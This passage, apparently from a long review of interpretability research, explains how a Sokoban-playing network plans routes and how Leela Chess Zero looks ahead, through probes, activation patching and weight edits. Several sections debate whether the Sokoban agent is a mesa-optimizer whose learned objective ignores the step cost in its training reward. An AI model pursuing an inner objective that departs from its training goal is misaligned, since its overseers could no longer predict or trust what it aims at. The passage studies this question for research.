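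The failure is visible in the path channels, where a route's activation fades as the route gets longer. In a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, it died out after 10 to 15 squares. As a rough illustration, if each extension passed on 90% of the activation, about a fifth would be left after 15 squares. The fading rarely matters on a training board, where the agent can use only 8×8 squares.

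Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The agent then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. It also solved the level with the dead end at sizes up to 40×40, whereas the unmodified network had solved it at 20×20 but not at 30×30. In the illustration, multiplying 90% by 1.2 gives 108%, so the activation would no longer fade.

Even with the larger weights, routes fade on still larger boards, and scaling the weights further can make the network unstable. The paper is inconsistent about which factor solved the 40×40 level. The main text says 1.4, but an appendix says 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

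Repairing a failure is a demanding test of an explanation, and the path-channel explanation partly passes. The researchers used it to predict that stronger connections would help, and they did. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the weights that maintain the hidden state, which suggests that the path channels are not the whole mechanism.

### Smaller networks, a ResNet and another game

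The DRC(1,1) also has a readable plan. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict its box directions, with an F1 score of 72.3%. The probe predicted moves in the near future well, but it was less accurate for distant moves than it was on the larger network, which is consistent with the smaller network's weaker play. The smaller network's plan also improves with thinking steps. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in two other variants, the DRC(9,1) and the DRC(1,9).

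The ResNet has no memory, so it must work out its plan again at every move. A probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, almost as high as for the DRC(3,3), and could predict about 80% of moves 50 steps ahead. The best probe on a single layer scored only 63.9%. The plan becomes more accurate across the early layers but not from one move to the next, and different layers probably hold different parts of it.

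Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a causal plan representation, but their ResNet results come from probes without interventions. The DRC also solves many more medium and hard levels than the ResNet, so the high score doesn't mean that the ResNet plans as well. Bush and colleagues also report evidence that a ResNet plans in Sokoban.

They also report preliminary probe results for a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, a small maze-chase game, which suggest that such plans may not be limited to Sokoban. They still consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any kind of environment.

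### What remains unexplained

Sokoban suits this way of planning unusually well because it has obvious places to start and end a route, and a push changes only neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that networks with other architectures, or trained on other games, may use quite different methods.

Even for this agent, they list two kinds of behaviour they can't explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which saves walking. They don't know how the network decides when to switch. Seemingly irrelevant changes, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly altering the shape of an obstacle, can also make it choose a different route, which isn't necessarily better.

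The first of these gaps is the more serious. The mechanism explains how the network finds a route for a box, but much of the difficulty in Sokoban is deciding which box goes where and in what order. Competition between directions on a single square isn't enough to determine this, because two boxes can approach the same target square along routes that never conflict. Bush and colleagues show examples where the network detects that two boxes are headed for the same target and sends one elsewhere, but nobody has identified which weights do this. Taufeeque and colleagues found a simple level where this correction fails, and the agent keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target square.

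## The Sokoban agent: whether it searches and what it aims at

Two papers by overlapping teams disagree about whether this network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded with low confidence that it doesn't. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), another version of the path-channel paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues wrote that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one.

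Both papers study the same trained weights. Their disagreement comes partly from new findings and partly from using words differently.

### The failed value probe

A network that picks the best of several plans should contain a value for each plan. To look for these values, the 2024 team trained probes to predict the output of the critic, which estimates future reward. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the critic's output that each probe explained. The ranges cover probes on different layers.

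| What the probe read | R² |
|---|---|
| The whole board | 97.7–99.7% |
| Averages over the whole board | 95.2–99.5% |
| A single square | 41.0–79.2% |

The agent stores its routes square by square, so the single-square probe had the best chance of finding separate values for rival routes, such as a high number along one and a low number along another. The researchers inspected the probe's output by eye and found no such pattern.

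They suspect that the other two probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. The path information on each square makes this possible, and the number of remaining steps almost fully determines the future reward.

This failure is weak evidence against search because the probe was never trained on the value of a plan that the agent considered and dropped. Its labels came from the critic, which gives one number for the whole position.

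### The comparison with A*

In the other negative result, thinking time did not track the number of positions that the A* search algorithm had to examine. A* chooses the next position to examine by adding the steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps still needed. Taufeeque and colleagues calculated that estimate by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target square, ignoring walls.

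The amount of work A* does depends on how misleading this estimate is and how many arrangements of the boxes are possible. Four boxes in an open room have an enormous number of possible arrangements, even if every box has a short route. The Sokoban agent extends the routes of several boxes at once, so it might need very little time for the same room. Its thinking time does rise with the length of the optimal solution, as expected if routes grow square by square.

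The comparison is therefore evidence against a search that resembles A*, but not against search in general. The 2024 team accepted this and wrote that the agent might search with a different heuristic. They considered their other evidence compatible with both search and gradual improvement of a single plan.

### What the weights added

The 2024 team had also seen weak evidence that the network considers alternative plans. In one level, their probe first predicted that a box would go down and right, and later predicted a different route. But they did not find two plans in the network at the same time, or a mechanism for choosing between them.

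The study of the weights found both in the level with two equally good routes, where the winner-takes-all weights suppress one route. It also showed how the network backtracks from walls.

The probes may have missed this partly because of timing. The 2024 team left the first five steps of each game out of their probe data because the plan was still forming then, and in the two-route level the competition ends within two steps.

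The word "agentic" in the 2025 claim distinguishes this network from transformers, which other researchers had earlier argued are mesa-optimizers because they can fit a linear regression to examples in their input. Taufeeque and colleagues call fitting a regression in this way "hardly agentic behavior".

### Testing the claim against the definition of search

The 2025 paper lists four components that a search algorithm needs and argues that the Sokoban agent has something like each of them.

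| Component | In A* | In the Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | The whole position | A separate route for each box |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Plan extension kernels |
| Heuristic for what to explore next | Steps so far plus estimated steps left | Straight lines before turns, and a pull towards boxes and targets |
| Value function for the final choice | Length of the path | Strength of the path activations |

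The pull towards boxes and targets appears only when they are at most 10 to 15 squares apart, and the researchers don't yet understand it.

A list of parts doesn't show that the parts work together as a search. The 2024 definition is a better test because it requires a system to generate several partial or complete plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the plan with the highest value. The definition is fairly broad, since a network can evaluate its plans with rules of thumb, without working out the exact position each would lead to.

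The agent generates several plans if a route for one box counts as a partial plan. Two routes can compete directly, as in the two-route level, or one can replace another that runs into a wall. But a plan for a whole level covers four boxes and the order in which to push them, and nobody has shown two such plans competing in the network.

For example, boxes A and B might each have a clear route to a target square, but pushing A first would block B. A program that searches over whole positions would simulate pushing A and detect that B was stuck on the resulting board. The Sokoban agent has no unified representation of a future board, so it would have to detect the problem in some other way, and it may well be able to. Taufeeque and colleagues report that some channels they couldn't label seem to matter on harder levels, and they suspect that these channels hold rules of thumb.

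It is harder to say whether the agent evaluates predicted outcomes. It does so for walls, because a route that would push a box into a wall receives a negative value that spreads back along it. But some of the other influences on a route's strength are unrelated to its outcome. In the two-route level, "down" beats "right" because the weights through which "down" reinforces itself are slightly larger. This is harmless when the routes are equally good, but a similar built-in preference, for straight lines over turns, initially sends the agent's route into the dead end in the 20×20 level.

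The ablation in the two-route level clearly showed that the winner-takes-all weights select between routes. But calling the winner the plan with the highest value may be circular, because if "value" just means activation, the strongest route has the highest value by definition. The condition is informative only if activation also tracks how good a route is by some independent measure. It does for routes blocked by walls, but apparently not for routes of different lengths.

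By the 2024 definition, the agent probably searches, in a loose sense, for single-box routes. The evidence doesn't show that it searches over solutions to the whole level.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The best candidate is the set of filters that start routes at target squares and block them at walls, together with the path activations these filters raise or lower. Whether this is explicit enough is partly a matter of taste, since the network has no separate score for how well a plan does.

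Taufeeque and colleagues vary in how strongly they put the claim. In their conference slides, they call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer but say they can identify only "sort of a value function". The title of their conference paper mentions planning but not search or a value function.

### Path activations as a value function

A *value function* gives a position, or a move in a position, a number that estimates how well things will go from there. The critic is one, and the 2025 claim is that the path activations act as a second, which nobody trained directly.

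Taufeeque and colleagues give several reasons to treat these activations as values. When a route hits a wall, the activations carry a negative result back to the junction where the route went wrong, much as a game-playing program passes the result of a line of play back to its first move. They determine which route the network keeps. They also give the rest of the network a simple way to influence the plan, since any channel can make a route more or less likely to be chosen by adding to or subtracting from the activation along it.

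The researchers also list ways in which these activations differ from an ordinary value function:

- A conventional program can store the value of a plan as one number. Here, squares on the same route can have different activations, and each one affects its neighbours in both directions. The effective value of the route is the state in which they settle.
- The agent handles each box separately, so a value belongs to a box's route and not to the position as a whole.
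- Each of the three layers has its own plan and its own values, which the researchers think lets the network search deeper.
- The values don't include the length of the plan.

Another difference is that the Sokoban agent can't easily keep a route while giving it a low value. It uses the same activations to represent the plan and its value, so lowering them also erases the route. A chess player, by contrast, can remember a line of play in detail and know that it loses.

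This makes it hard to test whether the activations really are values. The natural test is to raise the value of the losing route and see whether it wins. In this network, that edit would also strengthen the route in the plan, so it would probably win whether the activations represented its value or only the agent's commitment to it.

### A 13-step path over a 7-step path

If the path activations included the penalty for each step, the agent should choose a short route over a long one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with one box, one target square and two paths between them, a left path of 13 steps and a right path of 7.

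The agent usually finds the shorter of two routes. Each convolution extends a route by one square, so a short route usually connects the box to the target first. That route then grows stronger and suppresses the other. The network could therefore find the shorter route without comparing their lengths.

To remove the short route's advantage, the researchers wrote both paths into the network's starting state, stopping each two squares short of the target. Both paths then reached the target, and the network chose the longer one, on the left. The researchers attribute this to the straight-line kernels, which brought that path to the target with higher activation than the shorter one.

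They then changed the starting state so that the left path had three unfilled squares and the right path still had two. This time, the network chose the shorter path. The lengths of the complete paths had not changed, so a difference of one unfilled square was enough to reverse the choice.

The 13-step path is clearly worse under the training reward, because its six extra steps add 0.6 in penalties and delay the reward for completing the level. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that in this case the network prefers a valid plan that is closer to completion over a shorter one.

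The reversal is good evidence that the order in which routes connect matters more than their length. But the experiment used only one level, and its starting state may be one the network would never produce by itself. The long path also started with about eleven squares filled in and the short one with about five, which could have strengthened the long path for reasons unrelated to straight lines. Repeating the test in levels where the shorter path has the longer straight stretches would help separate these explanations.

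### Why solution times can't settle the objective

The most obvious way to find out whether the agent has absorbed the step cost is to see whether it solves levels quickly. Suppose that it can solve a four-box level in either 30 or 40 steps and never pushes a box off a target square. Without discounting, a solution with n steps earns

4 + 10 − 0.1·n,

which is 11 for the faster solution and 10 for the slower one. An agent that maximizes this reward would choose the faster solution.

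An agent that ignored the step cost might make the same choice, because the training discount of 0.97 per step also favours the faster solution. The completion bonus of 10 is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4.0 after 30 steps and 10 × 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 3.0 after 40. This difference is about as large as the one the step penalty makes without discounting.

| Possible objective | 30 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, no discount | 11 | 10 |
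| Completion bonus alone, discounted | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Reward without step cost, no discount | 14 | 14 |

Under the third objective, both solutions are equally good. But an agent with this objective would still tend to take the faster one if it built its routes the way the Sokoban agent does, because short routes usually connect first. Agents with any of the three objectives would therefore behave in much the same way.

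A slow solution also wouldn't show whether the agent aims to finish quickly. In one level described by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent without thinking steps pushes box C part of the way, puts A and B in place, and finishes C and D on the way back down. After six thinking steps, it puts B in place first and then has to go back for A, which takes longer. An agent that didn't aim to finish quickly might do this, but so might one that did and planned badly.

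The 2024 team got better evidence by changing the penalty for taking time during training. They added a "wait" move to the game and trained new agents for 800 million steps. Ordinary moves still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. With a smaller penalty for waiting, the agents waited more, and the total number of steps they spent waiting and walking in cycles stayed about the same or fell slightly. This supports the view that most pacing serves to gain time.

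It also shows that the step cost affects what agents learn, but not that a trained agent represents the cost. Training could produce a network that waits instead of pacing but contains no number for the step cost, just as a designer can account for the price of plastic without putting the price into the bottle cap.

### A different objective or an imperfect method

Taufeeque and colleagues treat the missing step cost as a benign difference between the agent's learned values and its training reward. In ordinary levels it probably is benign, since the agent's way of building routes tends to produce short ones anyway. On this reading, the agent aims to connect boxes to target squares regardless of route length, which would be a mild case of an inner objective that differs from the training reward.

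The agent might instead share the training reward's objective but pursue it imperfectly. A delivery driver who wants the shortest route might take the first one that comes to mind, because short routes usually come to mind first. A few detours wouldn't show that the driver doesn't care about distance. The Sokoban agent may similarly rely on a rule of thumb that worked well enough in training that the network never needed to compare lengths.

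The critic provides some support for this second reading. The success of the whole-board probes suggests that the network represents roughly how long its plan is, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic gets its estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. But the agent doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose its moves. The CoinRun agents show that a critic and an actor can follow different proxies, so a step cost in the critic is weak evidence of what determines the choice of route.

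The longer-path experiment somewhat favours the first reading. Both paths were in the network's state at the same time, so the information needed to compare their lengths was available, but the network removed the shorter one. The experiment gives no evidence that the network values speed when it chooses a route.

The two readings also imply different responses to better planning. If researchers gave the agent more time, or slowed the competition so that both routes could finish before either suppressed the other, an agent that valued speed should choose the shorter route more often, but one indifferent to length should not. The existing results with thinking steps don't show which reading is right, because extra time also helps the network find complete routes and avoid mistakes. A better test would use routes that the network has already completed.

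The agent doesn't appear to use length when choosing between routes, and its preference for short solutions comes largely from how quickly routes connect. Calling this a different objective goes slightly beyond the current evidence. It assumes that the mechanism that chooses routes also defines the agent's objective, and nobody has explained some of the agent's other behaviour, such as its choice of which box to push next.

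The same mechanism may also contribute to the agent's habit of pushing boxes onto target squares too early. Discounting gives the agent a reason to collect nearby rewards first, but a route to a nearby target also tends to be complete sooner than a route to a distant one. The habit therefore isn't clear evidence that the agent's inner objective includes the discount.

### Editing the target squares

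A more direct way to study the objective would be to change what the network represents as a target and see whether the agent pushes boxes somewhere else. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper reports doing this.

The closest attempt to change what the agent aims at used a probe that predicts which target square will receive the next box, with an F1 score of only 54.3%. When Taufeeque and colleagues used the probe to write a different target into the network, the agent's actions changed to match in 4.6% of cases on average, and in 13.2% by the most generous count. Even if this had worked, it would only have changed which existing target the agent chose, and would not have made it treat an ordinary floor square as a target.

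The eight entity channels, which mostly mark target squares, look suitable for such an edit. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the activations of the target channels with a correlation of 76.7%, higher than for any group of path channels. Some of these channels help stop routes from growing past a target.

A researcher could activate these channels at an empty floor square, suppress them at a real target, and check whether routes begin to grow towards the false target. The edit might fail even if the channels matter, because filters that respond to the picture also start routes at targets. The picture enters every layer on every pass, so new routes would keep starting at the real target. The researcher would have to cancel those filters' contribution too.

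Success would be open to the same objection as the cheese-channel experiments on the maze agent. An agent that pushes a box to a false target may still have its original goal and merely be mistaken about where the targets are. To change the goal itself, a researcher would have to leave the targets where they are and alter how the network responds to them, for instance by rewriting the filters that start routes at targets so that they respond to some other kind of square. If the agent then solved the new task competently, with the rest of its planning machinery unchanged, those filters would be a strong candidate for the part of the network that holds its objective.

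## Leela Chess Zero: evidence that the network looks ahead

A plan in Sokoban is a route across the board, so it is fairly easy to recognise in a network that stores numbers for each square. Plans are harder to recognise in chess because they are sequences of alternating moves by two players, and a single capture can change what many of the pieces can do.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. The program explores a tree of possible continuations, and the network suggests moves and rates the resulting positions. The engine as a whole therefore searches by design. To find out what the network does by itself, researchers remove the search program, give the network one position and run it once. The network's *policy* output is a probability for each legal move. Any lookahead that affects those probabilities must happen within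 that single pass.

### Sixty-four squares and fifteen layers

The best-studied version of the network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Like a language model, it keeps a list of numbers for each *token*. A token in a language model is usually a word or part of one, but Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, each with a list of 768 numbers. At the input, these numbers encode the piece on the square and which other squares at least one type of piece could reach from there in one move.

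Information moves between squares through *attention heads*. Each layer has 24 heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a number that sets how much information the first square receives from the second. These numbers form a 64 × 64 table with 4,096 entries, which the head recalculates for every position. The 360 heads have about 1.5 million entries in total.

In its last step, the network scores each move using only the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (its destination square). Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also represent future moves on the squares those moves involve, and designed their tests around that guess.

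The original network receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. The researchers fine-tuned a copy to do without the earlier positions, so that they could alter a board without inventing moves that led to it. The copy plays as well as the original. It has no memory, so it works out each move from the current position alone.

Estimates of the network's playing strength vary. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess rating of over 2600, well above most amateurs, for a slightly smaller Leela network without search. For *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran the network from the 2024 study on the same chess site, with some randomness in the opening moves. Its rating was between 2099 and 2306, depending on the speed of play.

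### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

A player can choose a reasonable move in many chess positions without calculating. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where that would be difficult, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle has one winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. Here, a "move" is one player's turn, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

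They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller chess network, with 390,000 weights, gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line.
- Leela gives at least 50% to each of those moves when it gets the position in which the move is due.
- The small network gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so there is usually only one reply to consider.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

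In one position, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Anyone who considered only the first move would see White giving away a knight.

### Patching the square of a later move

The first test is activation patching, which needs a slightly altered version of each position. The researchers generated many candidates by moving one piece or by adding or removing one pawn. They wanted changes that matter for reasons a weak player would miss, so they chose ones that reduced Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but affected the small network as little as possible.

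They then patched one square at a time, at one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move,

log odds = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the move's probability.

In the knight puzzle, the two inputs differ only on h6, so in the early layers patching that square has the largest effect, as expected. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, even though nothing happens there until the third move. In the late layers, the largest effect is on g6, from which the network reads off the first move.

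The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

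The opponent's move has no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that the move may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much representation. The squares that pieces leave also matter much less than the squares they move to.

The result shows that Leela needs some of the information stored on h4, but not what that information is. The activations might represent a rook arriving there two moves later, or just that h4 is a dangerous square for Black.

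### Heads that link present and future moves

In the second test, the researchers examined how information on h4 could affect a decision about g6. They patched the output of each attention head separately, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 entries is the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this entry would carry information from h4 to g6. The researchers set only this entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had much less effect.

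These results are striking for a change to one number in 1.5 million. They also imply that the entry has a smaller effect in most puzzles, so information about the third move must often reach the first by other paths, if at all.

Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do from a given square. The researchers looked through the attention tables and found 22 heads that mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected these heads help analyse the consequences of later moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could identify what it would attack from there.

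To test this, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, except to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle, but the same method there would cut everything the rook heads carry out of h4 except what goes to d4. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or the connections from a random square, made little difference.

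A random square is a fairly weak control, though, because Leela presumably uses its rook heads for the present position too, and many random squares have nothing to do with rooks. A better control would be a square that the same rook could reach but that plays no part in the solution. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that these heads probably have many simpler uses.

### Reading the third move

For the third test, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. Its design copies the way L12H12 compares two squares. Let h_y be the list of numbers for square y and h₁ the list for the first move's destination. The probe gives every square y the score

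(U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. It then converts the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form takes the predicted destination and predicts which square the piece comes from. In the knight puzzle, the first probe would start from g6 and should choose h4, and the second would start from h4 and should choose d4.

The probe's accuracy on held-out puzzles rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%.

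Such a high score is possible because the researchers had removed most puzzles in which the third move depends on an uncertain reply. A probe can't predict the third move reliably in those puzzles. The random copy doesn't show how well a probe could do on a trained network that recognises threats but doesn't look ahead. The small network used for filtering would be an interesting comparison, because it gives the winning moves little probability.

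In Sokoban, researchers also wrote a different plan into the network. That test would need adjusting for Leela, because the network gets a new position after each reply, so an edit made during the first move can't carry over to the third. Researchers could instead write a strong third move into a line that doesn't have one and check whether the line's first move becomes more likely. Jenner and colleagues showed that removing information about future moves made the right move less likely, but they didn't report an edit that made a chosen wrong move look good.

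### A second team and a second set of puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer of the same network solves but the final output gets wrong. This extends the evidence to puzzles that Leela fails to solve, although the researchers still included only those where Leela finds the player's later moves once the first has been played.

The results were similar. Patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% of cases it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 entries. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% when trained on solved puzzles. Probes on the random network also did worse on the new set, so part of the gap may be due to harder predictions.

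A separate team found the same pattern in puzzles selected for a failure, which is reassuring, but the replication used the same network and built on the original code. Its puzzles were also similar to the original ones, since 87.3% involved a sacrifice.

### Dependence on the type of position

Sacrifices are common in both sets, which affects how far the results generalise. In the original study, the second move lands on the same square as the first in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. This usually means the player offers a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects in the other 17%. In those puzzles, removing the single entry in L12H12 had less effect than removing the other 4,095, the reverse of one of the main findings.

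In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined this dependence in more detail. Cruz labels each puzzle by its sequence of destination squares, giving a new number to each new square. In the knight puzzle, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so its label is 112. A puzzle in which all three moves land on different squares is labeled 123.

L12H12 is by far the most important head in 112 puzzles. It matters less in the other three-move types, and in types 122 and 123 no single head has a strong effect. Within type 112, L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate. The knight puzzle is therefore a very favourable example. Another head, L12H17, plays a similar role in some longer puzzles, mostly ones without checkmate.

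Cruz also extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. How much a later move's destination mattered depended on the two moves before it, as these five-move puzzles show.

| Last three destinations | What typically happens | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
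| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The opponent moves, and the player takes on that square | 11233 | Very weak |

The order is the same for the third move, with the strongest effect in type 112 and the weakest in type 122. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's destination to the first move's. Cruz infers that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances into the future. The rule has exceptions. In type 12334, for example, the head mainly carries information from the third move, although the rule predicts the fifth.

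The evidence for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn, is weak. It comes from 2,200 puzzles, chosen with a looser filter because long puzzles are scarce. Patching the move's destination had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but that count includes the move it is about to make. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, though only in some types of puzzle.

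The probes also found the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had little effect, so it is unclear whether the network uses this information to choose its move.

This evidence doesn't establish how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim it does so in every position, and they list their narrow choice of positions as a limitation. They add that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

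### Memorised patterns as an alternative

A network with enough stored tactical patterns might produce the same results without working through any moves. One pattern might be "a knight can land near the king, a pawn has to take it, and a rook can then give mate". To recognise this pattern, the network would have to combine information about g6 and h4, so some head would carry information between them, and cutting that connection would make the network play worse. The rook heads would help establish that h4 is a mating square. A probe could learn that the rook goes to h4 in positions like this.

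The puzzle filter doesn't rule this out. It removes patterns that the small network knows, but Leela has about 280 times as many weights and could have learned many more. Work on related networks shows that such patterns exist:

- *Chessformer* (2026) trained a second network to break down the activations of Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players, into simpler features. Many correspond to standard tactics such as forks and pins.
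- Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did something similar with BT4, a newer Leela network. One feature marks squares where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate, although the squares it marks fit that description only 67% of the time.
- Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the skill setting of Maia-3 and found that the attention heads that matter for a move shifted to deeper layers. The size of the shift depended on the tactic and the piece, but didn't clearly differ between mates in one, two and three.

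The last result does not rule out that longer lines need more steps of calculation. Maia-3 has a different training goal from Leela, and the experiment measured how a skill setting changes the computation, not how the network handles a long line.

The best evidence that Leela doesn't simply store patterns is that it reuses the same attention heads. L12H12 links moves all over the board and at different distances, and the rook heads apply the same geometry to many squares. Separately memorised positions wouldn't need shared heads. But patterns can also be general, and Cruz concedes that the study can't be used to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

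The two explanations are hard to separate partly because they overlap. If a pattern includes "then the rook gives mate on h4", a network that chooses its move by recognising that pattern already counts as looking ahead. It is more useful to ask whether Leela can combine known moves into lines it has never seen. Cruz suggests testing it on positions unlike those in the training data, or on chess with slightly different rules.

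It would also help to separate puzzles by whether the third move is legal at the start. If it is, its destination might stand out because of a current threat. If the first two moves have to clear a path for it, a network that only detects current threats should miss the destination, so strong patching effects on that square would be much better evidence that Leela represents a future position.

Even then, the mechanism would be much less clear than the Sokoban agent's. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how Leela looks ahead. Lin and colleagues report recovering the same phenomenon, along with a more complete chain of computation, in one BT4 example, but a single example can't show that the chain is typical.

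The three tests together are good evidence that, in forcing lines that begin with a sacrifice, information about the third move affects the network's choice of the first move. The evidence is weaker for other positions and later moves, and the tests don't show how much of that information comes from learned patterns.

### Whether Leela compares lines

Following one line is easier than searching. A player who sees that a sacrifice leads to mate can play it without considering anything else. But if two lines look promising, the player has to decide which ends better.

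Cruz tested whether Leela makes such comparisons, using puzzles in which it gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move also needed a clear continuation, the player's four destination squares (two in each line) had to be different, and the puzzle's main line could not end in checkmate. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles qualified, and the patching results cover groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

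Patching the destination square of the first move in one line (B) made the first move of the other line (A) more likely. This was bound to happen if the edit damaged B, because the network reads B's first move from that square and the move probabilities must add up to one. But patching the destination of B's third move often had the same effect, which suggests that the later part of each line influences the choice between them.

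But this doesn't require a step in which the network compares the lines. Suppose first moves A and B each have a probability of 50%, and an edit lowers B's raw score by 0.5 without changing A's. When the network converts the scores into probabilities, A's probability rises to 62%. Any network that outputs move probabilities compares scores in this way, even if it scores each move without looking ahead. Measuring the two raw scores separately would show whether the edit affects only B.

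Cruz also found that L12H12 seems to handle the two lines largely independently. The results for BT4 are similar. Lin and colleagues listed the 100 features that most influence each of the network's two favourite moves. On average, the two lists shared only about 7% of their combined features, and removing a feature affected the rest of its own list more than the other list. The researchers call this parallel reasoning but note that it is consistent with the design of the output stage, which scores each move from its own two squares.

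Leela could handle the lines separately and still be searching, since the two-route robot also traced its corridors separately before taking the better one. Leela would be doing something similar on a small scale if each first move's score reflected how its line turns out. The patching results are compatible with this, but they don't show that the information on the third move's square is an evaluation of an outcome. A more direct test would edit only that evaluation to make the end of the weaker line look better, then check whether the network chose that line.

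The tests also avoid much of what makes search in chess difficult. In most positions, the opponent has several reasonable replies, and a move is only as good as its result against the best of them. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with an obvious reply, and Cruz required a clear reply in both lines. If Black could answer the knight on g6 in two ways, White would need a good third move against each. A network that considered only one reply to each move could pass every test described here and still miss another reply that refutes its plan.

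## Leela Chess Zero: what it was trained for and what decides its moves

Leela's goal in looking ahead may not be to win. Its policy output learned to match the choices of a search program, and wins and losses affected it only indirectly. There is also evidence that the network sometimes finds a winning move partway through its computation and then outputs a different one.

### Two outputs, two training signals

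Besides its policy output, Leela has a *value* output, which estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A third output estimates how many moves the game has left. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, part of the project's own documentation, describes how the engine's search program uses the network. (Lc0 is short for Leela Chess Zero.) The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. At each point along the way, it takes the move with the highest

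Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Here c is a constant, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_total is the number of visits to the position. Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network evaluates each new position, and the search updates Q for the moves that led to it. When the search stops, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

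The formula lets the search choose a move other than the one with the highest policy probability. Suppose c is 2 and the search has visited a position 16 times. A quiet move has a policy probability of 0.8, 15 visits and an average value of 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A sacrifice has a policy probability of only 0.1 and a single visit, with a value of 0.9, so it scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The search therefore visits the sacrifice next. If the sacrifice's value stays high, it will end with the most visits.

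The training data come from games in which Leela plays against itself, with the search choosing the moves. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the two outputs learn from different parts of these games. The value output learns from the final result. The policy output learns from the search's visit counts: if 744 of 800 visits went to the sacrifice, its target probability is 93%. With v_m as a move's share of the visits and p_m as the policy's probability for it, training reduces the cross-entropy

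−Σ v_m · log p_m,

which is lowest when the policy matches the visit shares exactly.

"Trained only on outcomes" therefore fits the value output but not the policy. Suppose Leela finds an excellent move early in a game, blunders later and loses. The value output learns that the early position led to a loss, while the policy still learns to play the excellent move. Game results still influence the policy through the values that guide the search. Both outputs also use the same 15 layers, so both training signals shaped those layers.

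The visit counts also depend on more than the chance of winning. The search tries every legal first move at least once, so even a hopeless move has a small target probability. In the run that produced this network's training data, the search slightly favored shorter wins. This is a little like the per-step penalty that doesn't seem to affect the Sokoban agent's choice of routes.

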